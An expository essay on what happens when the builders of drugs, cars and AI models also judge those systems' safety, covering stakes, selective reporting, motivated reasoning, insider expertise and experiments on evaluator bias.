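# When the people who build a system also judge its safety

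## Who checks a system, and what counts as a stake in its success

People who build a system often also judge whether it is safe. Drug companies run trials of their own drugs, car companies test their own cars, and AI companies examine their own models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A person or company that does both is a builder-assessor. Builder-assessors usually know the system better than anyone else does, but they also have a stake, meaning anything an assessor gains or loses by the verdict. Researchers in medicine, psychology, transport and AI have asked whether such a stake changes how people judge and report risk.

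Suppose a surgeon has spent six years developing a new way to repair a torn knee ligament and runs a trial of it. She uses her technique on half the patients and the standard one on the rest. A year later, she examines every patient herself and scores how stable the knee is. She recognises her own incisions, so she knows which repair each patient had, and many of the knees are borderline.

In self-driving car tests, the company, more than any one person, both builds the system and judges its safety. It pays a safety driver to sit behind the wheel and take over when the car errs. If the car is slow to brake for a cyclist and the driver brakes instead, the company's engineers replay the recording and decide whether the car would have stopped anyway.

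An AI company's testing team works under a launch deadline. The online essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* imagines a team that planned to run a test ten times but reports the result from five runs because colleagues are ready to release the model. That result can be accurate, but it is noisier, because halving the number of runs multiplies the standard error (the usual measure of chance scatter in an average) by about 1.4.

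### First, second and third parties

Standards bodies sort assessors by their relation to the thing they assess. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines a first-party assessment as one carried out by the provider of the product. Designers, owners and investors count as first parties. A second party, such as a buyer, has a user's interest in the product, while a third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work.

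Writers on AI use these terms differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared system of reporting AI flaws, follows the common AI scale, in which first-party evaluation is done by the developer, second-party evaluation by someone the developer contracts, and third-party evaluation by someone independent of the developer. The same job can be classified differently under the two schemes. For example, an AI company might hire a firm for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. On the AI scale, the firm is a second party. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, it is a first party if the company controls its work, and it may be a third party if the company only pays for the work.

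Even within AI, the label "third party" covers a range of arrangements. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, applies it both to outsiders who choose their own methods and to outside experts who design tests for the developer's internal use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a survey of the field as it stood in December 2025, found that third-party assessments varied substantially in scope, access and rigour. Participation was voluntary, and a few developers accounted for most of it. The survey counts OpenAI and Anthropic's testing of each other's models as progress. Neither company controls the other, but they are competitors, which the label "third party" doesn't show.

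### Kinds of stake

Financial stakes are the easiest to spot. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, the rules of an international committee of medical journal editors, lists employment, consultancies, shares, patents and paid expert testimony. It also lists personal relationships, rivalries, academic competition and intellectual beliefs. The editors say that such ties do not always distort a paper, but they ask authors to declare them so that readers can judge for themselves.

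Accountants have a more detailed list, because their profession depends on outsiders believing them. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide to the international ethics code for accountants, lists five threats to an auditor's independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. The code itself (IESBA, 2024) gives examples for accountants employed by the company whose books they keep, and those examples apply with little adjustment to people who judge the safety of a system they built.

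Incentive pay is a self-interest threat, and the AI equivalent is an engineer who holds shares in the company whose model she tests. Concern for one's career is an intimidation threat, and the code's example is an accountant who faces dismissal over a disagreement about how to report a figure. Authorship of the design is a self-review threat. An accountant who wrote the feasibility study for a purchase and then decides how to account for the purchase is judging a decision he helped bring about. The surgeon who judges her own technique faces the same threat, even if she earns nothing from it. Loyalty to colleagues is a familiarity threat, which the code illustrates with an accountant's long association with the people who make the business decisions.

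Belief in the mission fits the accountants' list less well, and it may matter more in AI than in auditing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list ideological commitments alongside financial ties as things that could decide a finding in advance. They also point out that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff. The two groups often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks are serious, so an evaluator who has no contract with a developer can still be reluctant to embarrass people she knows.

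Outsiders also have a stake in being let back in, which insiders mostly lack. IFAC gives the example of an audit firm whose important client threatens to dismiss it for wanting extra time to examine overseas transactions. In AI, outsiders may risk losing access to the model as much as the fee, and they can feel that pressure even if nobody threatens them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work on "structural capture", the idea that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access.

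Most of these stakes favour a good verdict, but some favour a bad one. A rival company gains if the system looks bad, and an outside evaluator whose reputation rests on finding dangers that others missed may gain too. Independence therefore means having no stake in the verdict and not being controlled by anyone who has one. Being outside the company does not guarantee this, and in practice independence is a matter of degree.

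### How each field tests, and who decides

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to the new treatment or to a comparison, follow both groups for a set time, and record how each patient fares. The difference in outcomes between the groups is the effect size. Chance assignment makes the groups alike at the start. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) explains that it does not stop staff from treating the groups differently afterwards or from reading their results differently. Large trials often have a data monitoring committee, a group outside the trial team that sees interim results and can advise stopping the trial. The investigators, sometimes with the company that funds the trial, analyse the data and write the paper. For a new drug, a government regulator then decides whether doctors may prescribe it. A new surgical technique usually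 needs no such approval, so surgeons and hospitals decide whether to adopt it based on what its developers and others have published.

A road-testing programme has no comparison group. The company drives its cars over many miles with safety drivers aboard and logs each disengagement, when someone switches the automated system off or the safety driver takes over. Engineers replay these moments, often in simulation, to work out what would have happened without the disengagement, and they change the software accordingly. When the company thinks the system is good enough, it removes the safety driver. Some governments require a permit for that step, but the agency that grants it works largely from records the company has compiled.

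According to the Frontier Model Forum, internal teams at AI companies test a model in two stages before release. They first measure whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors may help at either stage, but the developer chooses when and how deeply they are involved. The developer also normally decides whether to release the model, so building and judging are less separate in AI than in any other field.

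### Where a stake can act

A stake in a system's success can influence which tests evaluators choose, how they judge ambiguous results, and what they report. Kalkar and colleagues write that an evaluator's ties should not determine which evidence counts, how to interpret it, or what to publish. They also observe that the leading AI companies largely control these decisions for their own models, as well as who runs the tests and who pays.

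The choice of tests comes earliest and is the hardest for an outsider to see. A surgeon can enrol patients with simple tears, and a car company can log its miles on wide, dry roads. An AI team can test for the dangers it already has safeguards against, or spend two days trying to draw out a dangerous ability when a determined attacker would spend two months. Every resulting figure may be correct, so a reader who checks the arithmetic will find no errors.

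Someone then has to interpret ambiguous results. An assessor may have to record a slightly loose knee as either "mild" or "moderate", or a simulated car may stop half a metre short of a cyclist under one assumption about the wet road. AI results leave a surprising amount of room for this kind of judgement. The Frontier Model Forum notes that small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's score, and that scoring methods can carry biases their designers did not recognise. A score just under a danger threshold can therefore be taken as a reason to proceed or a reason to test again. Even honest assessors can show what medicine calls observer bias, a systematic shift in what they record caused by what they hope or expect to see.

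The last stage is reporting, which is selective when someone publishes or passes on the favourable results and leaves out others. This can happen inside a company, between a tester and her manager, as well as between the company and the public. The stages can overlap, as with the team that stopped at five runs. Suppose the team stops at five if the results are reassuring but would have gone on to ten if they were worrying. Over many such tests, its published figures will be biased towards reassurance, because further runs dilute only the worrying averages.

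### Independence, blinding and competence

Blinding means keeping an assessor from knowing which patients received the treatment under test. Blinding and independence can each exist without the other. Monaghan and colleagues describe a trial of heat treatment for chronic back pain in which surgeons inserted a catheter into every patient's spinal disc. A separate technician then connected it to a generator and either delivered the heat or did not. If a surgeon in that trial had invented the treatment and owned the patent, she would have had a stake in its success, but she could not have favoured the treated patients as long as the blinding held, because she would not have known who they were. Conversely, a doctor from another hospital with no tie to the inventor is independent, but her expectations can still bias her scores if she has read which operation each patient had.

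Blinding mainly protects the scoring of results from bias. The inventor can still choose the patients and measures, and can withhold the scores. Blinding is also difficult when a company tests its own model, because the team knows whose model it is. The company could hide from its graders which of several models wrote an answer, but it can't hide the model's identity from the person deciding whether to release it.

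An assessor's competence is a separate matter from impartiality. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) write in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute, that the value of an assessment depends on the assessor's impartiality, consistency and competence, and on the standard applied. An impartial assessor who does not understand the system will miss problems. Insiders have the advantage here, and the Frontier Model Forum credits them with deep knowledge of their systems, but outsiders can bring specialist skills and methods that the company lacks.

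Even skilled evaluators can do little without access. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that AI developers have limited what outside evaluators could see and given them very little time. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access similar to that of its staff. This would narrow the knowledge gap between outsiders and staff, but the outsiders' independence would depend on other terms, above all who controls publication.

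Adan and colleagues hold that independent evaluation needs three separate things: free judgement, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to keep testing over time. Their example is a joint exercise in 2025 in which government AI safety institutes tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record shows no model that Kenya ran itself. Kenya had no evident stake in the results, but it may not have been able to evaluate the agents alone.

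### What ideal evidence would look like

The best study would randomly assign which assessors have a stake in a system's success, and give both groups the same system, access and time. It would then follow the system in use to see which group judged the risk more accurately. Comparing their assessments alone can't show this, because invested assessors who report less risk may be lenient, or they may know something the independent assessors don't.

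Real studies fall short of this. Laboratory experiments can assign the stake at random and show everyone the same evidence, but the stake is usually small and the participants have built nothing. In clinical trials with two sets of assessors, both judge the same patients, but they typically differ in whether they know who got the treatment, so the comparison mixes the effect of expectations with that of any stake. When researchers compare whole studies by who paid for them, the studies may also differ in their patients, doses and measures. Crash investigators often get excellent access, but they start from a failure and have no matching set of uneventful drives to compare it with. Employees who speak publicly about their company's testing have seen it from inside, but they are self-selected and have their own loyalties and grievances.

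Comparisons between AI companies' evaluations and outside ones are flawed in a different way, because the outsiders have usually had less access and less time, and sometimes another version of the model. Testers with poor access tend to miss abilities that a model has, which probably makes outside verdicts milder. If an outside team still finds more danger than the developer did, that is fairly strong evidence that the developer's tests were too gentle, although outsiders can also overestimate a danger they were unable to examine closely. We learn very little when an outside team finds less danger, because poor access could explain the difference.

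## Why a stake could change a judgement of risk, and why insiders may still judge better

A company's stake in a system could lead it to judge the system's safety too leniently in at least three ways. The company may stand to lose less than other people would if the system failed. It may run several tests and report only the ones that went well. Its staff may also come to believe what they want to be true. Only the third requires anyone inside the company to misjudge the risk, so a dangerous release doesn't by itself show that the testers were biased.

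### Honest beliefs, different payoffs

Suppose releasing a system brings a benefit B and has a probability p of causing a harm C. Release is worthwhile if B is greater than p times C, so p must be below B/C. With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1,000, measured in the same unit, the limit is 1%. If the builder gets the whole benefit but bears only 100 of the harm, its own limit is 10/100, or 10%.

Now suppose the builder and an outside assessor both estimate the risk at 5%. The builder expects to gain 10 and lose 5, so it wants to release the system. The outsider counts everybody's losses, which come to 50 on average, and wants to stop it. They agree about the evidence, but if they reported only "acceptable" or "unacceptable", a reader would probably think that one of them had misread the tests.

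AI developers seem to bear only part of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms fall on third parties, such as people shown in sexual images made without their consent. Companies also have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed or hard to trace.

Doctors have reasoned with thresholds like this for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two, which doctors can use to decide whether to withhold treatment, test first, or treat. AI developers can also test before deciding whether to release a system, but testing takes time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The developer therefore has a reason to stop testing sooner than the public would like, even if it is honest about what it has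 found.

The same arithmetic applies to spending on safety. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. The firm's possible loss depends on how capable its AI is (θ) and how badly a breach would hurt the firm (λ). If λθ is 1 or less, the firm does best to spend nothing on extra security. Above 1, it does best to buy √(λθ) − 1 units of security for each unit of AI it deploys. A firm for which λθ is 4 therefore buys one unit of security per unit of AI, which halves the chance of a breach through the new systems. If nine tenths of that loss fell on other people, λθ would be 0.4 and the firm would spend nothing, even though it had judged its own risks correctly.

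Different payoffs can also make a builder stricter than the public would be. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the choice between restricting an AI model and letting anyone download it, finds that a company can prefer restriction when release would be better for the public, or the reverse. For example, restriction protects the company's subscription revenue but stops outsiders from using the model for defence. A builder that receives only part of the benefit of release may therefore have a lower threshold for acceptable risk. If release were worth 200 to everyone together and 10 to the builder, the public's threshold would be 20% and the builder's would still be 10%.

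Payoffs can also influence a company's safety policy, which it writes before it tests anything. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of dangerous ability that leading AI companies have set and finds that they differ substantially. Outsiders often can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold, because companies rely on internal tests. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much extra harm to expect, whereas OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model can cross OpenAI's "High" level without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues propose a common measure of expected harm, which multiplies the number of attempted attacks a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm each success does. They stress that their own figures are illustrative. A shared measure would at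 least show whether a company had set its limit at 10% or 1%.

### Honest tests, selected results

Suppose an unsafe system has a 30% chance of passing a safety test. If the builder runs five independent tests, the system has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all of them, and so about an 83% chance of passing at least once.

A reported pass is weaker evidence of safety if the builder was prepared to keep testing until the system passed, even if the builder ran every test properly and the pass was real. Suppose half of all such systems are safe, and that a safe one passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. If the builder planned only one test, a pass raises the chance that the system is safe from 50% to 75%. If the builder would have run up to five tests and reported only a pass, a reported pass raises it to just 55%. If the reader could see all five results, and they were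 one pass and four failures, the chance that the system is safe would be about 1 in 800.

A stake can change a judgement of risk without any plan to deceive. When a system fails a test, its builders look for a fault in the test, and they often find a real one, such as a broken script or an ambiguous question. They fix it and run the test again. They have much less reason to look for faults in a test that the system passed.

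Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The site let some companies do this and publish only their best score, which pushes published scores upwards. These scores measure popularity, not safety, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the same leaderboard. Their main proposal is for the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions.

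The 83% figure assumes that the tests are independent, but real tests usually overlap. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that choosing the best of 27 related versions requires the same statistical correction as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the versions are. If five safety tests overlapped so much that they were equivalent to two independent tests, an unsafe system would pass at least once 51% of the time.

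People can easily overestimate how alike the tries are. Yang and Chen trained five versions of one small model and found that their answers, pooled over all the questions, had a correlation of 0.90. The scores a leaderboard would rank had a correlation of only 0.46, because the ranking weighted a large and a small set of questions equally, and most of the chance variation came from the small set. Under a different model of chance, this second correlation rose to 0.92. Outsiders seldom know how many hidden tries there were, let alone how correlated they were.

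Hiring outside assessors doesn't remove the problem if the builder decides which assessments to publish. Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled companies that obtain several credit ratings for an investment they are selling and disclose only the most favourable. The disclosed ratings are too high even though every agency's estimate is unbiased. The problem is worse for complicated investments, on which ratings differ more, and competition among agencies also makes it worse. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* shows that this works only if investors can't tell whether a missing rating was bad or never existed. If they knew that the seller had withheld a rating, they would assume the worst. An AI company that commissioned three audits and published one would likewise benefit if outsiders couldn't tell whether there had been others.

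### Motivated reasoning and moral seduction

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. The standard account is still *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where she wants a particular answer. A person with a directional goal can't just decide to believe the answer she wants. She searches her memory for facts and rules that support it and assembles them into a case she thinks would convince a neutral observer. If she can't build a respectable case, she gives up the conclusion. The search feels like ordinary thinking, and she doesn't notice that she would have found different facts if she had wanted a different answer.

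The surgeon who scores her own knee repairs might record one patient's slightly loose knee as "mild" because she remembers that he was tense during the examination. When a patient who had the standard repair has an equally loose knee, she might record "moderate" without asking herself whether he was tense too. Both scores are defensible, but over a hundred patients, such scores would make her technique look better than it is.

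Wanting to be accurate helps, but the timing matters. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people made fewer errors if they expected to have to justify their judgements, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. A manager who waits until the results are in to ask her team to be objective may be too late.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues applied this psychology to auditors in their 2006 paper *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, published after the collapse of the American energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. They call their account moral seduction. In their view, most professionals don't notice how pressure to slant their conclusions builds up. Companies choose their auditors and can dismiss them, and auditors often go on to work for their clients. By 1999, the big accounting firms made 70% of their profits from consulting and other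 non-audit services. Auditors also judge accounts prepared by others, and people approve someone else's biased proposal more readily than they would make one themselves. An AI tester who signs off a risk report drafted by her colleagues is in much the same position.

Moore and colleagues describe how an auditor might drift into fraud. In the first year, he accepts a practice that is barely within the rules. The next year, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor says nothing, because objecting would raise the question of why he accepted the earlier accounts. In the third year, he approves a clear violation and hopes the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth, he and the client are hiding what they have done. He never faced a single choice between honesty and fraud, and at each step speaking up would certainly have hurt him right away, while staying silent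 only risked disgrace later.

If this is right, punishment such as prison may deter someone who lies about her figures, but it does little to correct someone who believes them. However, Moore and colleagues offer the four-year story as a hypothesis about Andersen, and they acknowledge that studies disagree about whether high consulting fees biased auditors.

People also tend to think a stake won't bias their own judgement. In *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji argue that people see themselves as moral, competent and deserving, and so don't recognise their own conflicts of interest. They cite five studies in which about 85% of participants rated themselves as more objective than their average peer. They also quote the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that anyone who devotes an important part of their life to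 an activity will value it more than they did before, and that this usually isn't dishonesty.

A weak point in the theory is that a builder may be optimistic because of what she has seen, not because of what she wants, since she has usually watched her system work thousands of times. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe this as a problem of observational equivalence, because wishes and prior beliefs usually favour the same conclusion and can produce identical judgements. They think both usually contribute. It can even be reasonable to examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. An engineer who has traced nineteen alarms to a faulty sensor has good grounds to suspect the sensor when the twentieth goes off, though the strength of those grounds depends on how well she investigated the first nineteen.

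### The case for insiders

That engineer knows things that no visitor could learn in a week. Insiders can read the raw logs, look inside the system, and repeat a test the same evening if a result looks odd. Because they built the system, they have the skills to understand what they find. They also remember failures that outsiders never heard about, such as the winter when the braking software classified wet leaves as a wall, or the fix that worked in simulation but failed on the road. An insider can go straight to the weakest part, which an outsider would have to guess at, and she may well be stricter about it than a stranger would be, because she knows how hurriedly her team patched it.

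Moore and colleagues concede that the people who know most about a subject usually have a stake in it. Choosing an independent judge therefore often means giving up some expertise, and accountants have argued about this trade-off for decades. Moore and colleagues want companies to change their audit firm after a fixed period, perhaps five years, so that auditor and client don't become too close. Opponents reply that a new firm doesn't know the client and will miss things. When Moore and colleagues wrote, studies of compulsory rotation had given mixed results.

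Better evidence for insiders comes from science funding. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied the committees that decide which medical research projects the US National Institutes of Health will fund. Some reviewers had cited an applicant's work in their own papers, which suggests that they worked on closely related topics. Li found that reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased about them, and that the benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. She estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

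Li's study supports a moderate version of the case for insiders, because it shows that removing biased assessors can make decisions worse. But the reviewers were judging work close to their own, not their own work, so they had a smaller stake than a builder has. Li also measured quality by later citations. And the consequences of a mistake were less serious, since a poor grant wastes money, while a poor safety verdict can kill people.

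Insiders also have reasons to fear a bad outcome. A car company whose test vehicle kills someone may lose its permit, customers and investors, and victims can sue. In the threshold model, these losses raise the builder's share of the harm. If that share rose from 100 to the full 1,000, the builder's limit would fall from 10% to 1%, and its interests would match everyone else's.

How much caution liability adds depends on its design. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to build a very powerful AI. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so fear of one doesn't affect a company's choice between going first and going second. In the model, some caution returns if whoever deploys first must put down a deposit, which is refunded only if the system proves safe. The larger the deposit, the more the system must be worth before deploying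 it pays. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that making the company that supplies an AI model liable for accidents can increase safety spending, but in some cases the supplier charges its business customers higher fees and leaves its investment in safety unchanged.

Moore and colleagues also argue that the threats of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation are distant and uncertain, while the pressure to please a client or a superior is present every day. These threats mainly affect the firm, whereas an individual auditor's career may depend on keeping one important client happy. Similarly, an AI tester may have changed jobs long before anyone discovers what she missed.

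### Weighing bias against noise

Statisticians typically compare an assessor who leans in one direction with one who is erratic by their average squared error, where lower is better. An assessor's bias is her average error, and her spread is how much her estimates scatter around their own average (the standard deviation). Her average squared error equals her bias squared plus her spread squared.

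Suppose that assessors rate a system's danger on a scale from 0 to 100, and that we compare them by their average squared error, which is the square of their bias plus the square of their spread. An insider underestimates the danger by 3 points on average, with a spread of 2, so her error is 9 + 4 = 13. An outsider has no bias, but he has had poor access and his spread is 4, so his error is 16. The insider is the better judge. If her bias were 4, her error would be 16 + 4 = 20, and the outsider would be the better judge. The two would be equally accurate if her bias were about 3.5.

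Squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but in safety work an underestimate is usually worse. If the errors follow a bell curve, the insider with a bias of 3 underestimates the danger by more than 5 points about 16% of the time, compared with 11% for the outsider, even though her average squared error is lower. Underestimates larger than 6 points are more likely to come from the outsider. So the better choice depends partly on whether moderate or very large underestimates cause more harm.

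The number of judges also matters. The average of four outsiders whose errors are independent has a spread of 2 and scores 4, which easily beats the insider. The average of four insiders who share a bias of 3 scores 10, because averaging reduces their spread but not their shared bias. The outsiders' advantage shrinks if they all work from the same limited information, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. Better access also helps. If it cut one outsider's spread from 4 to 3, he would score 9 and beat the insider on his own.

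### Telling the explanations apart

Payoffs, selection and motivated reasoning can all produce the same mild verdict, but it should be possible to tell them apart. One test is to ask an assessor for a public estimate, which goes to the company, and a private one, which she is paid for if it is accurate. If only her payoffs differ from other people's, she can distort the public estimate and still get the private one right. If she has persuaded herself, both will be biased in the same direction. Selection would not show up in either estimate, because each honest estimate is unbiased. It would show up only when someone compared the published results with the complete set. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran experiments of this kind and note that people may alter a private estimate just to stay consistent with what they have said in public.

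Researchers can also vary the kind of stake. If payoffs cause the bias, it should grow with the money and disappear for someone on a fixed fee. If motivated reasoning causes it, loyalty to a colleague may be enough to produce it. Moore and colleagues suggest that money could affect private beliefs less than loyalty does. Someone who argues a case for pay knows why she argued it, but someone who argues it for a colleague may find it easier to conclude that the case was good.

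People need a plausible case for what they want to believe, so motivated reasoning should distort outcomes that are open to interpretation, such as "mild" or "moderate" looseness in a knee, more than hard ones, such as deaths. Chugh and colleagues describe a study in which people overestimated their general concern for the environment but were more realistic about how much they recycled, which others could check. Selection can distort even hard outcomes, because a company can leave a whole trial unpublished.

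Honest expectations and wishes can both influence how people judge vague outcomes, so researchers can't tell the two apart by comparing vague outcomes with hard ones. To separate them, researchers have to assign the stake at random, preferably to people who had no opinion beforehand.

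## Experiments that give people a side and then ask for a fair judgement

Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have shown people the same evidence, randomly assigned each person to one side of a dispute or a deal, and then asked for an honest judgement, often with a bonus for accuracy. The groups start out alike, so any difference in their judgements that is too large to be chance comes from the side they were on.

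### Auditors and hired agents

The experiment closest to real safety work used professional auditors. In the first of three experiments published in 2010, Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five short cases to judge. Half read that the company in each case had hired them as its external auditor, and half read that they were working for an investor considering buying into it. The accounting rules gave no clear answer in any of the cases. In one, a company pays $200 million for most of a losing American football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12 million, and records the $212 million difference as an asset called goodwill.

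Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor did so 21% of the time. The company's auditors also chose more favourable figures when they worked out the accounts themselves, but that difference could well have been chance (p = 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold). Half of the auditors produced their own figures before they saw the company's. If people find it easier to approve someone else's slanted figure than to produce one, the bias should have been smaller in this half, but the order made no detectable difference.

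The stake was imaginary, since nobody could lose a client. The auditors were also wary of bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's disgraced auditor. The true difference may therefore be larger than 8 percentage points, although the evidence that there is any difference is not very strong (p = 0.037).

In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people to act out the sale of a company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same background on a firm that settles disputes online. The agents first commented on the valuations of the people they worked for. They then gave the experimenter a private valuation, which neither the buyer nor the seller would see. Agents earned an extra $3 of real money if this figure was within $3 million of a valuation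 by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. Even so, the sellers' agents valued the firm at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

Some agents received a fixed $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some hoped for further business from their client, worth up to $10. Pay made no detectable difference to the private valuations. Even agents on the fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring anyone, favoured their own side. This counts against the idea that payoffs alone cause the bias. However, the 56 agents were split across six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each, so a moderate effect of money could easily have gone undetected.

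Pay did affect what the agents told their clients. About half of those on a fixed fee or a share of the gains endorsed their client's valuation outright, compared with 17% of those hoping for future business. But when this last group suggested changes, two thirds of their suggestions were for a more extreme figure in the client's favour, so their lower rate of endorsement doesn't show that they were more independent.

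The third experiment varied how well agents knew their clients. All the agents received a fixed fee. Some never met the client, some sat next to the client but only exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes chatting with the client about home towns and hobbies before starting. The private valuations again differed by role, at $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. Closeness had no significant effect. Agents who never met their client leaned towards that client's side by $1.4 million on average, and the others by $3.5 million, but this difference could also be chance (p = 0.11). Having a client seems to have been enough to bias the agents, even without a financial incentive or personal acquaintance.

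The agents were partly aware of this but greatly underestimated it. In the second experiment, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their private figure by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. Agents also overestimated their own accuracy. In the third experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25% were.

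### Forensic experts who thought the case was real

American courts sometimes decide whether a sex offender who has served his sentence is too dangerous to release, and each side can hire an expert to score the risk. In real cases, experts for the prosecution tend to give higher scores than experts for the defence. But lawyers choose their experts, and may choose ones who already lean their way. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, point out that only a true experiment can separate this selection effect from adversarial allegiance, the pull towards the side that is paying.

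In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists into believing that one side had hired them. The experts received free training on two risk scales and agreed to return a few weeks later for paid scoring. When they did, a lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, he spoke for about 15 minutes and the experts earned $100 a file. They all then scored the same offenders from real files with the names removed. Only four of the experts guessed that something was wrong.

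The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations for one offender. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. Differences were larger on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), averaging about 3 points. Pacific Standard reports that when the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than 6 points higher in 29% of the pairs, compared with the fewer than 3% expected from ordinary scatter.

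The gap was smaller on the other scale, the Static-99. According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a blog post about the study, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders. The theory of motivated reasoning predicts this smaller gap, because the Static-99 relies mostly on facts like age and past convictions, while the PCL-R asks for more interpretation, such as whether an offender is "glib" or "superficially charming".

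Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most people in the field try to be objective and that only some of the experts in the study scored with a bias. Averages can't show how many, because a few large shifts and many small ones can produce the same gap. The study also had no neutral group, so most of the shift could have come from either side. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to the bias, public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

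The quality of the evidence can limit allegiance. McAuliff and Arter (2016) asked 100 experts on child witnesses to review a police interview with a five-year-old that was either fairly sound or full of leading questions. The experts favoured the side that had approached them, but only when the interview was fairly sound. The title of Palo Alto University's article about the study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, suggests the opposite. Even with the sounder interview, the bias was in which points the experts planned to raise in court. Their ratings of the interview's quality and the child's accuracy did not differ significantly by side. This suggests that an assessor can rate the evidence fairly and still give a slanted account of it.

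### Learning your side before or after the evidence

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues, reports the original version of a much-used experiment in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, guessed what a judge had awarded, said what they thought would be fair, and tried to agree on a settlement. Some learned which party they were before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. According to Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the payments were small, at $1 for a guess within $5,000 of the award and $1 for every $10,000 won or saved in the bargaining.

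In this series of experiments, people playing the motorcyclist predicted awards almost twice as large as those predicted by people playing the driver. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that people who learned their role only after reading the evidence and making their predictions showed no such bias. They also settled more easily, although by then they had as much to gain from winning as anyone else, so having a side seems to bias people mostly while they read the evidence. This may be because it is easier to read a file in a slanted way than to abandon a fair estimate one has already made. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found a substantially smaller effect in the same direction.

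Builders are always in the first group because they have a side before any test results exist. An outside assessor could in principle be in the second group, by judging the results before learning whose system was tested.

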